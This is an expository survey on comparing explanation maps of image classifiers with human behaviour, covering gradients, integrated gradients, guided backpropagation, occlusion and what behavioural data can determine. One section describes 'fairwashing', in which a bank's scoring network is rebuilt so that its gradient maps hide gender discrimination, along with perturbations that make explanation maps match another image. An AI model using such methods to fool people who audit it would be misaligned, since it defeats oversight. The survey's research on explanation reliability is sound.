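# Comparing the explanations of two vision systems from their behaviour alone

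## The problem: explanation tools need access that the second system may not give

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. Nearly all current ones are artificial neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps (layers) whose numerical settings (weights) come from training on many labelled photographs. A network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why it chose a label, so researchers have built tools that explain a single decision after the fact. These tools usually produce an attribution map, which gives each pixel of an image a score for its contribution to the decision. Vision scientists have long wanted something similar for people, which could be compared with the maps for networks, but most of the tools that produce those maps do not work on people.

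In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) gave people and monkeys an object discrimination task, in which an observer sees an image and then picks which of two objects it contained. For example, a photograph of a bear appears for 100 milliseconds, a blank grey screen follows for another 100, and then the observer sees two pictures, one of a bear and one of a dog. The set has ten kinds of object, so every bear photograph has nine possible wrong answers. A network can take the same test by computing a score for each object, with the higher score counting as its choice.

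Suppose a person and a network both pick the bear, here and on most other photographs. Their matching answers don't show whether they relied on the same features. The person may have gone by the ears and muzzle, and the network by the texture of the fur or the river behind the animal. A researcher can compute a map for the network to check, but the person offers no function to differentiate and no weights to inspect, only a record of choices. How much that matters depends on what access each kind of map requires.

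### Maps from gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats a network as a function $F$ from $n$ input values to a number between 0 and 1. It defines an attribution for the input $x$, relative to a neutral baseline $x'$, as a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. Attribution methods differ in how they define "contribution".

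Saliency, the simplest of the gradient-based methods, puts a derivative there. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier so simple that it needs no explaining, one that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of a weight then tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like this, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

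$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the score the network gives to class $c$ (bear) for the image $I$, and $w$ is the gradient, the list of the score's derivatives with respect to every input value. A colour image has red, green and blue values at each pixel, so each pixel has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's saliency.

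One backward pass computes the whole map by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the class score back to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure, so anyone who has the weights already has the software for it. The pass needs both the weights and the intermediate values that the layers produced for this image, and nobody has the equivalent of either for a brain.

Saliency is known to miss some important inputs because a derivative describes only what happens very near the image. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The ReLU, a standard component of vision networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ its derivative is zero, so saliency assigns the input no importance, even though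 moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if the evidence for a bear in a photograph is already overwhelming, small changes to the ears no longer move the score, and the ears may fade from the saliency map.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the derivatives along a straight path from the baseline to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

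In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

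The baseline for images is usually plain black. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel then scores zero however the network uses it. This is a problem when the object itself is black, such as a black bear. A related method, input × gradient, takes less computation because it multiplies each input value by its derivative at the image itself instead of integrating along the path.

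Raw gradients also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, deal with this by adding random noise to the image $n$ times, computing a map $M$ for each noisy copy, and averaging:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

SmoothGrad can average maps from any gradient-based method, so it needs the same access as that method. Captum, the software library that Muzellec and colleagues used, implements SmoothGrad as NoiseTunnel, so "noise tunnel saliency" in their results means SmoothGrad applied to plain saliency.

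### Maps from an altered backward pass

Deconvolution, which goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, and guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a year later, also run backwards through the layers. They differ from the gradient in what they do at each ReLU. An ordinary backward pass lets the signal through wherever the value that entered the ReLU on the way forward was positive. Deconvolution ignores the forward value and lets the signal through wherever the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation demands both. With made-up numbers:

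| Value entering the ReLU, forward | Signal arriving from above, backward | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| +1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The formula for guided backpropagation in Al-Ghetaa (2024), in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Explainability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, has only the condition on the backward signal. Anyone who implements it as printed gets deconvolution's rule at the ReLUs.)

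Guided backpropagation and deconvolution discard negative signals, which removes everything that counts against the class and leaves a cleaner picture. As Springenberg and colleagues point out, this also means that neither method computes a true gradient. For example, a contrived network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ outputs zero for every input, just like a network with no connection to $x$, and the gradient is zero for both. But at $x = 1$, guided backpropagation lets the signal through the positive branch and blocks it in the negative branch, giving $x$ a score of 1. Deconvolution does the same. The map therefore depends on how the network's arithmetic is arranged as well as on its output. No amount of input and output data could recover such a map, because two networks with different maps can produce identical data.

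### Maps from outputs alone

Occlusion needs none of this. Zeiler and Fergus covered up portions of the input image and watched what happened to the classifier's output. In Al-Ghetaa's notation, a mask $M$ marks the covered region and the region's importance is the drop in the score,

$$\Delta F = F(I) - F\big(I \odot (1 - M)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask slides across the image and the drops make up the map. If the image measures 224 by 224 pixels and the mask is a 16-pixel square that moves without overlapping itself, there are 196 positions, and the job takes 197 runs of the network including one on the intact picture. Feature ablation generalises the idea: it replaces any chosen set of input values with a neutral value and records the drop. (Muzellec and colleagues describe ablation as switching off channels inside the network, which would take internal access.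 Al-Ghetaa's formula changes only the input.)

So not all explanation tools need access to the inside of the network. Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024), in *Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, come close to saying that they all do when they list "the need for full model access" among the obstacles to using these tools. Muzellec and colleagues write, more carefully, that most of the techniques require complete access to the network's architecture and parameters. This is a fair description of how people normally run the software, since nine of their twelve methods use a backward pass, but not of what the maps depend on. Of those nine, only guided backpropagation and the plain and noise-tunnelled versions of deconvolution alter the signal inside the network. The other six use ordinary derivatives, which a researcher can estimate from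 outputs alone.

The recipe is the one from a first calculus course. Run the network on the image, nudge a single input value by a small amount $h$, run it again, and divide:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S_c(x + h e_i) - S_c(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ stands for a change to the $i$-th value only. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Muzellec and colleagues used, holds $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Running the system once for each value and once for the untouched image takes 150,529 queries, or two and a half minutes at a thousand images a second. Integrated gradients multiplies the number of queries by the number of points on the path, so 20 points require about three million queries and 300 points about 45 million. This is slow but feasible for a network on one's own machine.

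This assumes that the system returns scores without noise and to many decimal places. An error of size $\epsilon$ in each score can cause an error of $2\epsilon/h$ in the derivative, and $h$ must be small for the approximation to hold, so even slight errors are greatly magnified. A commercial service that rounds its scores will return the same scores after most single-value nudges. If it returns only the winning label, the estimated gradient is zero almost everywhere. Even exact probabilities are not quite enough, because Simonyan and colleagues differentiate a class score, and probabilities determine only the differences between class scores. For a choice between a bear and a dog, though, that difference is arguably what one wants.

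Gradients are far harder to estimate from a person than from any such service. A person gives only a choice, which is right or wrong, so the nearest thing to a score is the proportion of correct choices over many trials. Suppose, generously, that changing one colour value of one pixel raises a person's accuracy on the bear photograph from 90 to 91 per cent. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 90 per cent, each from $n$ trials, is about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / n}$. For the shift to be two standard errors, each version of the picture needs $n = 7{,}200$ trials. The full map for this one photograph would take more than a billion. The experimenter also can't keep showing a person the same picture, because people remember what they have seen. Muzellec and colleagues showed each participant each image only once for this reason.

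The obstacle depends on the method. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution need access to a system's internals, so an outsider can't obtain their maps for a system that keeps its internals closed. Saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (when it wraps one of these) and occlusion need only responses, but a person can't give as many as they require, or make them exact enough. Coarser questions can be answered with fewer and less exact responses. Psychologists have relied on such questions for decades, for instance in the Bubbles technique, which reveals random patches of a picture and records which ones help.

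### One network, several maps

Even full access to a network does not determine a single explanation, because different methods produce visibly different maps for the same network and image. Al-Ghetaa, following earlier work by Krishna and colleagues, calls this the disagreement problem.

Explanation methods can disagree even on functions small enough to work out by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of the output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input one half. Occlusion resets one input at a time to zero and gives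 each a full 1, because the output falls to 0 in both cases. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring integrated gradients to Shapley–Shubik here is "somewhat subjective".

Other differences are artefacts, and it is hard to tell the two kinds apart. A standard check is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the score drops sharply. But the altered picture is unlike anything in the training set, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of the altered picture, a misbehaving network and a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

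Muzellec and colleagues measured the disagreement using 11 network architectures and 12 attribution methods. For each of 200 test images, they rescaled every attribution map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then computed the L2 distance between pairs of maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). Some pairs came from different methods applied to the same trained network, and others from the same method applied to networks trained from different random starting points. The maps varied far more across methods than across training runs ($p < 0.001$), and the researchers conclude that the choice of method drives most of the variability.

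Explanation methods clearly differ, but the comparison with independently trained networks is weaker than it looks. Muzellec and colleagues report that they took publicly available networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer for five passes over 1,400 images. If the networks in the comparison were trained this way, the "independently trained" networks shared nearly all of their weights, and their maps could hardly have differed much. Networks trained from scratch would be a fairer test.

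The distance measure is also biased towards the reported result. For two maps rescaled in this way, the squared distance equals $2n(1 - r)$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $r$ is the entrywise correlation between the maps. Occlusion produces blocks and saliency produces speckle, so their maps can correlate poorly even when both centre on the bear's head. Integrated gradients has negative scores and saliency, as Simonyan and colleagues define it, has none, which lowers the correlation further. Part of the distance between methods therefore comes from texture and sign convention rather than from differences in which parts of the picture they mark as important. Still, anyone who refers to "the network's explanation" should name the method, and any comparison of two systems has to use the same method for both.

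### When both networks are open

If the second system is another network and its files are available, a researcher can compute both maps with the same method and compare them directly. The researcher can also go beyond maps, which show where in the picture the evidence lies but not which features the network uses there. Two networks' maps may highlight the same wing, though one network uses its colour and the other its outline.

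Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare networks by their visual concepts. They gather the images that one network assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and record the activations of one layer (its intermediate values) as a matrix $A_1$ with a row for each patch. They then factorise it, $A_1 \approx U_1 W_1$, into ten concepts (the rows of $W_1$) and a table $U_1$ of how strongly each patch expresses each concept. Next they fit a sparse linear regression that predicts $U_1$ from the second network's activations on the same patches. If the predictions for a concept correlate well with its column in $U_1$, the two networks share that concept. In their example, both networks have something corresponding to a background of sky, but only one represents a blue jay's tail well.

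Kondapaneni and colleagues test whether a missing concept matters by replacing the real column with the predicted one, rebuilding the activations, running the rest of the network on them and checking whether its label changes. This gives a richer comparison than any pair of heat maps could, but it needs activations from both networks at every stage, so it can't be used when either system is a person or a model available only through a web service.

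### Judging a machine's explanation by a person's

Although people offer little access to their visual systems, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) give one reason to compare networks with them in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, a three-page commentary from which the behavioural method grew. They observe that there is no ground truth for what makes an explanation good, and that different methods lead to different conclusions about the same network. They propose judging an attribution method by how well its maps match explanations derived from the behaviour and neural activity of people and monkeys.

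Kar and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, methods that give more brain-like explanations are more promising. One reason is that the best networks increasingly make the errors that people make, so it is reasonable to expect some similarity of mechanism. Another is that the primate brain is robust, flexible and good at generalising, though they do not claim that it is an optimal system for machines to copy.

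The condition "all else being equal" matters a great deal. Suppose that a network really does recognise bears by the river. An accurate map of its decision would highlight the water, while a map of a person's decision, if we had one, would highlight the bear's head. If we scored maps by their similarity to the person's, the accurate map would do badly and an inaccurate one that traced the bear would do well. Sundararajan and colleagues show a possible real case, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients highlights pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. They suggest that the setting may be contributing to the prediction. Hamarneh and colleagues (2023) make the general argument in a position paper on plausibility, their word for how reasonable a machine's explanation is compared with a human one. They argue that optimising for plausibility is sometimes harmful and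 never makes a model more understandable, transparent or trustworthy.

The objection weakens the proposal as a test of attribution methods alone. A poor match with people may mean that the method is inaccurate, or that it is accurate but the network sees differently from people, and the match alone cannot show which. The objection matters much less for another use of the same comparison. A vision scientist who wants a hypothesis about which pixels people rely on can look for the combination of network and attribution method that best fits people, without needing to know which of the two is responsible for the fit.

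Both uses require a human counterpart to the network's attribution map, but nobody can obtain one at the same resolution. Alghetaa and colleagues, and later Muzellec and colleagues, therefore compute attribution maps for only one network, the explained model. They treat the other system, the comparison system, as known only by its responses, even when it is a network whose internals they could inspect.

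Published papers use the names for these roles in opposite ways. In the conference abstract *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) call the explained model (the network ResNet-50) the "target" and the comparison system (AlexNet, an older network that stands in for people) the "reference". Their other 2024 paper does the same. Muzellec and colleagues (2025) swap the labels, calling the system with full access the "reference" and the one that shows only its behaviour the "target". The procedure is the same under both naming schemes. The researchers mask photographs according to the explained model's map, show the masked photographs to both systems, and check whether the two get the same ones right.

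## What behaviour can and cannot determine about an explanation

Comparing two systems' responses to masked photographs can reveal only explanations that those responses determine, so a researcher has to identify which attribution methods produce such explanations before measuring anything. Some attribution maps depend only on a network's outputs, while others, such as those from guided backpropagation, also depend on how the network computes them.

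### Networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input. They propose that functionally equivalent networks should always get identical attributions, and they name this axiom implementation invariance. Their appendix contains a small pair of such networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

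The two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. This changes the inner sum only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both outputs are zero. At the input $(3, 1)$, both networks output 1 and have gradient $(1, -1)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks, because the gradient is zero over the first half of the path and $(1, -1)$ over the second.

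The agreement holds in general. A derivative describes how a function's output changes with its input, and the chain rule gives the same derivative however one splits the function into steps. The exception is the corner of a ReLU, where no derivative exists and software fills in a conventional value. Integrated gradients uses only gradients, so it is invariant too. SmoothGrad also satisfies the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Occlusion satisfies it because it uses only outputs.

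Guided backpropagation and deconvolution break the axiom, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) note in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. In the network $f$, the signal that arrives at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the way back is −1. Both methods discard negative signals at a ReLU, so the map at $(3, 1)$ is $(1, 0)$. Removing the two inner ReLUs leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2)$. If the inputs are raw pixel values, which are never negative, this doesn't change the output for any possible image. But the −1 now reaches $x_2$ without passing through an inner ReLU, so the map becomes $(1, -1)$.

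The map $(1, 0)$ also describes $f$ poorly. It gives $x_2$ a score of 0, but when $x_1$ is above 1, raising $x_2$ from 0 to $x_1 - 1$ steadily lowers the output to zero. In a large network, the user also has to decide which ReLUs to alter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes one variant that alters only those in the convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) and another that alters all of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that guided backpropagation produces similar-looking maps even after someone replaces the weights with random values.

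The same weakness can appear in a full-sized network. Layer-wise relevance propagation is another method with its own rules for the backward pass. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a way to rebuild VGG19, a standard image classifier, without changing what it computes. In the rebuilt network, nearly all of the method's attribution moved to parts of the picture that had no influence on the score.

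Behaviour might still predict the maps from these methods reasonably well for networks built in similar ways, but implementation invariance is no reason to expect this.

The axiom also concerns output scores, while a person gives only choices. Two systems can make the same choices and still have different gradients. Suppose that one system answers "bear" whenever $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is positive, and another whenever $(x_1 + x_2 - 1)(1 + x_1^2)$ is positive. The extra factor is always positive, so the two systems make the same choice on every input. But at $(1, 1)$ the gradients of their scores are $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$, so the first system's map gives the two inputs equal weight, while the second's gives $x_1$ twice the weight of $x_2$. The proportion of correct choices over many trials recovers some information about the scores, as long as a higher score goes with a more reliable choice.

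### The same answers from different circuits

Even when two functions match perfectly, the steps that compute them can differ. At the input $(3, 1)$, the first inner ReLU outputs 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, have terms for the two levels of agreement. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match as well:

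$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i \quad \text{at each layer } i, \text{ for inputs from a distribution } D,$$

where $\mathbf{s}_i$ stands for the values that the explanation gives for layer $i$ and $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the values that the model actually has there. If someone explained $f$ by describing the arithmetic of $g$, the explanation would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

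In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out what it would take to tell such cases apart. They compare a recurrent network of four noisy units, in which signals loop back, with a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel one way. For any given input, the two systems produce each output with the same probability, but they are organised differently inside. He and colleagues quantify this difference using integrated information, a measure from a contested theory of consciousness of roughly how far a system's parts act as a whole. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

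He and colleagues prove that an experiment which is sure to establish a true claim about a mechanism, and which has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting a false one, needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Here $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For trials that set the input and read the output, $D^*$ is zero, so no number of trials can show that the recurrent network is integrated. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials.

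The two systems match only at one fixed delay between input and output, so an experimenter who could read the output at other times might be able to tell them apart. But He and colleagues prove that for every recurrent network and any delay, there is a feed-forward network that behaves identically at that delay.

Ordinary training also produces different circuits for the same task. He et al. looked for the smallest set of components that carries a network's answer. They replaced the components' activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In two training runs of the same language model that differed only in their random seed, the smallest set was one attention head (a component that moves information between words) in one run and five in the other. The runs' accuracies on the task were 99 and 97 per cent.

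Recovering an attribution map is a more modest goal than recovering a circuit. A gradient depends only on a system's input-output function, so two systems with the same function have the same gradient even if their circuits differ. Behaviour can therefore determine the gradient in principle, but a perfect match between a person's map and a network's would not show that the two compute in the same way.

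### When two cues always occur together

"The same function" has so far meant equal outputs for every possible input, which nobody can check. There are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour channel, and nearly all of them look like static. Experiments use a few hundred or a few thousand photographs, and two quite different functions can give the same outputs on all of them.

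Let $x_1$ be 1 if a bear's head is visible in an image and 0 if not, and define $x_2$ the same way for a river. System A outputs $x_1$ and system B outputs $x_2$. Suppose that bears' heads and rivers always appear together in natural images, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every natural image.

| Image | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, with a bear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
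| Natural, without a bear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bear photograph with the head hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B agree on every natural image, even though their gradients, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, are orthogonal. Showing more natural images therefore cannot distinguish the two systems. One image with the head hidden can, because it lies outside the natural set.

Real photographs are less extreme, but cues tend to occur together. Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) observe that when two features often co-occur, a model can put weight on either or both. Chance in training may determine which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Retraining with a different random seed changed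 which features ranked highest in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets the paper surveyed.

Much of the work by Caraker and colleagues concerns decision-tree models on tables of data, not image classifiers, but the core proof requires only that equally good models can rank the features in opposite orders. So A and B could easily be one architecture trained twice. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but reports a tie between interchangeable features. This is sensible for describing a dataset but would not help compare A with B, because the tie hides the one way they differ.

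### Sufficient and necessary cues

Hiding a cue doesn't always expose a difference. Suppose now that A answers correctly if either cue is present, while B needs the head.

| What remains visible | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Head and river | correct | correct |
| Head only | correct | correct |
| River only | correct | fails |
| Neither | fails | fails |

Both systems remain correct when only the head is kept in the image. A researcher who ran only that test might conclude that both rely only on the head, but keeping only the river shows the difference between them.

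A set of features is *sufficient* for a system on a given image if the system still answers correctly when only those features remain. A set is *necessary* if the system fails when those features are removed and everything else remains. The head is both sufficient and necessary for B. For A, the head and the river are each sufficient, but neither is necessary because either can take the other's place. A fails only when both are removed, so only the pair together is necessary.

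Each masked image tests whether the visible features are sufficient and whether the hidden ones are necessary. The river-only picture shows that the river is sufficient for A and that the head is necessary for B. When a researcher masks a photograph according to a map, keeping the highest-scoring pixels tests whether they are sufficient, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. With real observers, both tests take many trials. In the two-choice task of Muzellec and colleagues, for example, a system that sees neither cue will still guess correctly half the time.

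Attribution methods differ in how they handle a pair of cues that can replace each other. A smooth version of A is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, which equals 1 when either cue is 1. For a photograph with both cues, the methods give:

| Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion, one cue at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) |

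Occlusion tests whether each patch is necessary by hiding one at a time, so it assigns no importance to a cue that has a substitute. The gradient is likewise zero, because when one cue is fully present, a small change in the other does not change the output. Integrated gradients assigns importance to both cues because its path passes through images in which both are weak.

The result therefore depends on which model is explained. If B is explained, its map ranks the head first, and the head-only and river-only pictures together show how A differs. If A is explained, the two cues tie in its map under all three methods, and which one the mask keeps depends on how the software breaks ties.

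An experimenter can test all four combinations of two cues being present or absent, but a photograph divided into 196 patches has $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$, combinations of visible and hidden patches. Masks based on a map cover only a few of these, so two systems that respond alike to those masks may still respond differently to others.

### Altered networks and altered images

Masked photographs can separate A from B precisely because they are unnatural, and for the same reason the results need careful interpretation. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, $(0.9, 0.1)$, exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4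 times income, and changes the score to

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income} + 1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}).$$

The new term is zero for every real applicant, so every decision stays the same. But the gradient is now $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, and gender looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues show that the same trick works on image classifiers. They assume that natural images lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in the space of all $D$ input values, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. A classifier's outputs on natural images determine how its output changes along the surface but not in directions that leave it, and most directions do. They prove that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all natural images and has a gradient map close to the target. With map entries scaled to lie between −½ and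 ½, the mean squared error between the two maps is at most $d/D$. If photographs varied in 1,000 independent ways (an invented figure), the bound for 150,528 input values would be about 0.007.

To build such classifiers, Anders and colleagues trained a copy $\tilde g$ of a network $g$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i) \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t \rVert^2,$$

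where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the copy's map, $h^t$ is the target and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. Their target was a picture of the number 42. On three standard sets of small images, the copies' maps for new test images closely resembled the 42, while classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single altered network was enough to fool the gradient, input × gradient and integrated gradients.

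This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the original and the copy are different functions that agree on natural images. The altered bank's gradient is also a correct derivative, but it does not describe how the bank's decisions vary among real applicants.

Masking can mislead in the same way. If a researcher takes an applicant with an income of 1 (in rescaled units) and taxes of 0.4, then sets the income to zero without changing the taxes, the altered score drops by about 400 while the original score barely changes. The test correctly shows that the two scoring rules are different functions, but the researcher could wrongly infer that they treat real applicants differently.

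Anders and colleagues point out that ordinary training, even without sabotage, also leaves these off-surface directions undetermined, so part of any gradient map is essentially random. They propose removing that part by projecting the gradient onto the surface of natural images. In the example of the bear and the river, where A outputs $x_1$ and B outputs $x_2$, natural images lie along the line $x_1 = x_2$, and projecting $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ onto that line gives $(½, ½)$ in both cases. The projected gradient contains only what natural images can determine, so it cannot distinguish a system that uses the head from one that uses the river. Estimating the surface also takes a lot of computation, about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one of the three image sets.

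Explanation maps can change drastically even when the network stays the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) added a barely visible perturbation to a photograph, chosen so that its map would match that of a different photograph. A picture of a dog, for example, could be given a cat's map. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, on 100 images each. The network's label never changed, and its outputs hardly changed.

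Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect to the sharp bends that ReLUs put into the network's function, which let the gradient change direction over a tiny distance. Smoothing the function removes most of the effect, and SmoothGrad helps about as much. This is a reason to prefer smoothed maps in a behavioural comparison, because two photographs that look the same to a person will get much the same responses, and those responses can't reflect a map that differs greatly between them.

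### From a map back to behaviour

There are also limits on what a comparison of maps can reveal about how two systems behave. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, which means that if a function is a sum of separate terms, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own term. Both properties hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a popular method that averages over a set of baselines.

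Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for classes of models as rich as neural networks, no test based on the score from a complete and linear method is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising an input a little would raise the output. A one-input example shows why. Let one function be $x/2$, and let another rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then fall to ½ at $x = 1$. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of ½ at $x = 1$ in both cases, because completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from the baseline. But raising $x$ further increases the first function and decreases the second. The plain gradients, ½ and −1, have the right signs.

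Conversely, two models can behave identically near an image and still have different attributions for it, because integrated gradients depends on each model's behaviour along the whole path from the black baseline to the image.

The theorem's guarantee is strict, since the test must succeed for every model in the class. A user who knows more about the model may do better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then querying it many times. By that standard, masking does not need a map to justify it. If the question is whether a person can recognise the bear without its head, showing them the headless picture answers it more directly than comparing maps.

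### Does similarity show a shared mechanism?

Vision scientists who can record brain activity face a version of the same problem. In representational similarity analysis, they show the same pictures to a brain and a network, tabulate how much the pattern of activity in each differs between every pair of pictures, and check how well the two tables agree. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that a good match does not establish a shared mechanism.

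How we measure the difference between patterns of brain activity can change the conclusion. Euclidean distance takes into account the average level of activity in a region, which correlation ignores, so choosing between them means making an assumption about which features of the activity the brain uses. Ramírez and colleagues recorded responses to faces seen from five angles in the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. With correlation, the data favoured the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single angle. With Euclidean distance, the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views fitted the data equally well.

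People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely on texture. Yet Grujičić cites evidence that such networks match human brain activity as well as other networks do. If objects with similar textures also tend to have similar shapes, a system that tracks texture and a system that tracks shape will produce similar tables. Grujičić is writing about the analysis of neural activity, but this part of the argument applies equally to behaviour. The same natural photographs may be easy or hard for two systems that use different cues.

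The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue instead that networks already resemble the brain closely enough to count as mechanistic explanations of it. On their view, a mechanism can be a fairly abstract description that leaves out many details. Grujičić accepts that explanations may be abstract but replies that someone still has to show which properties matter for recognising objects. One test would be whether a measure of neural similarity predicts how similarly two systems perform, including the errors they make on unusual pictures such as silhouettes.

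The best response to underdetermination is to intervene. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, examine two studies that do so. Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design artificial images that would drive chosen sites in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their usual maximum, or activate one site while keeping the others quiet, and they had considerable success. Sexton and Love replaced the activity in a layer of a network with recorded brain activity, and the network could still do its task. Grujičić and Illari conclude that these methods improve prediction and control, but they do not think either study explains object recognition, partly because the two suggest conflicting accounts of which part of the brain does what.

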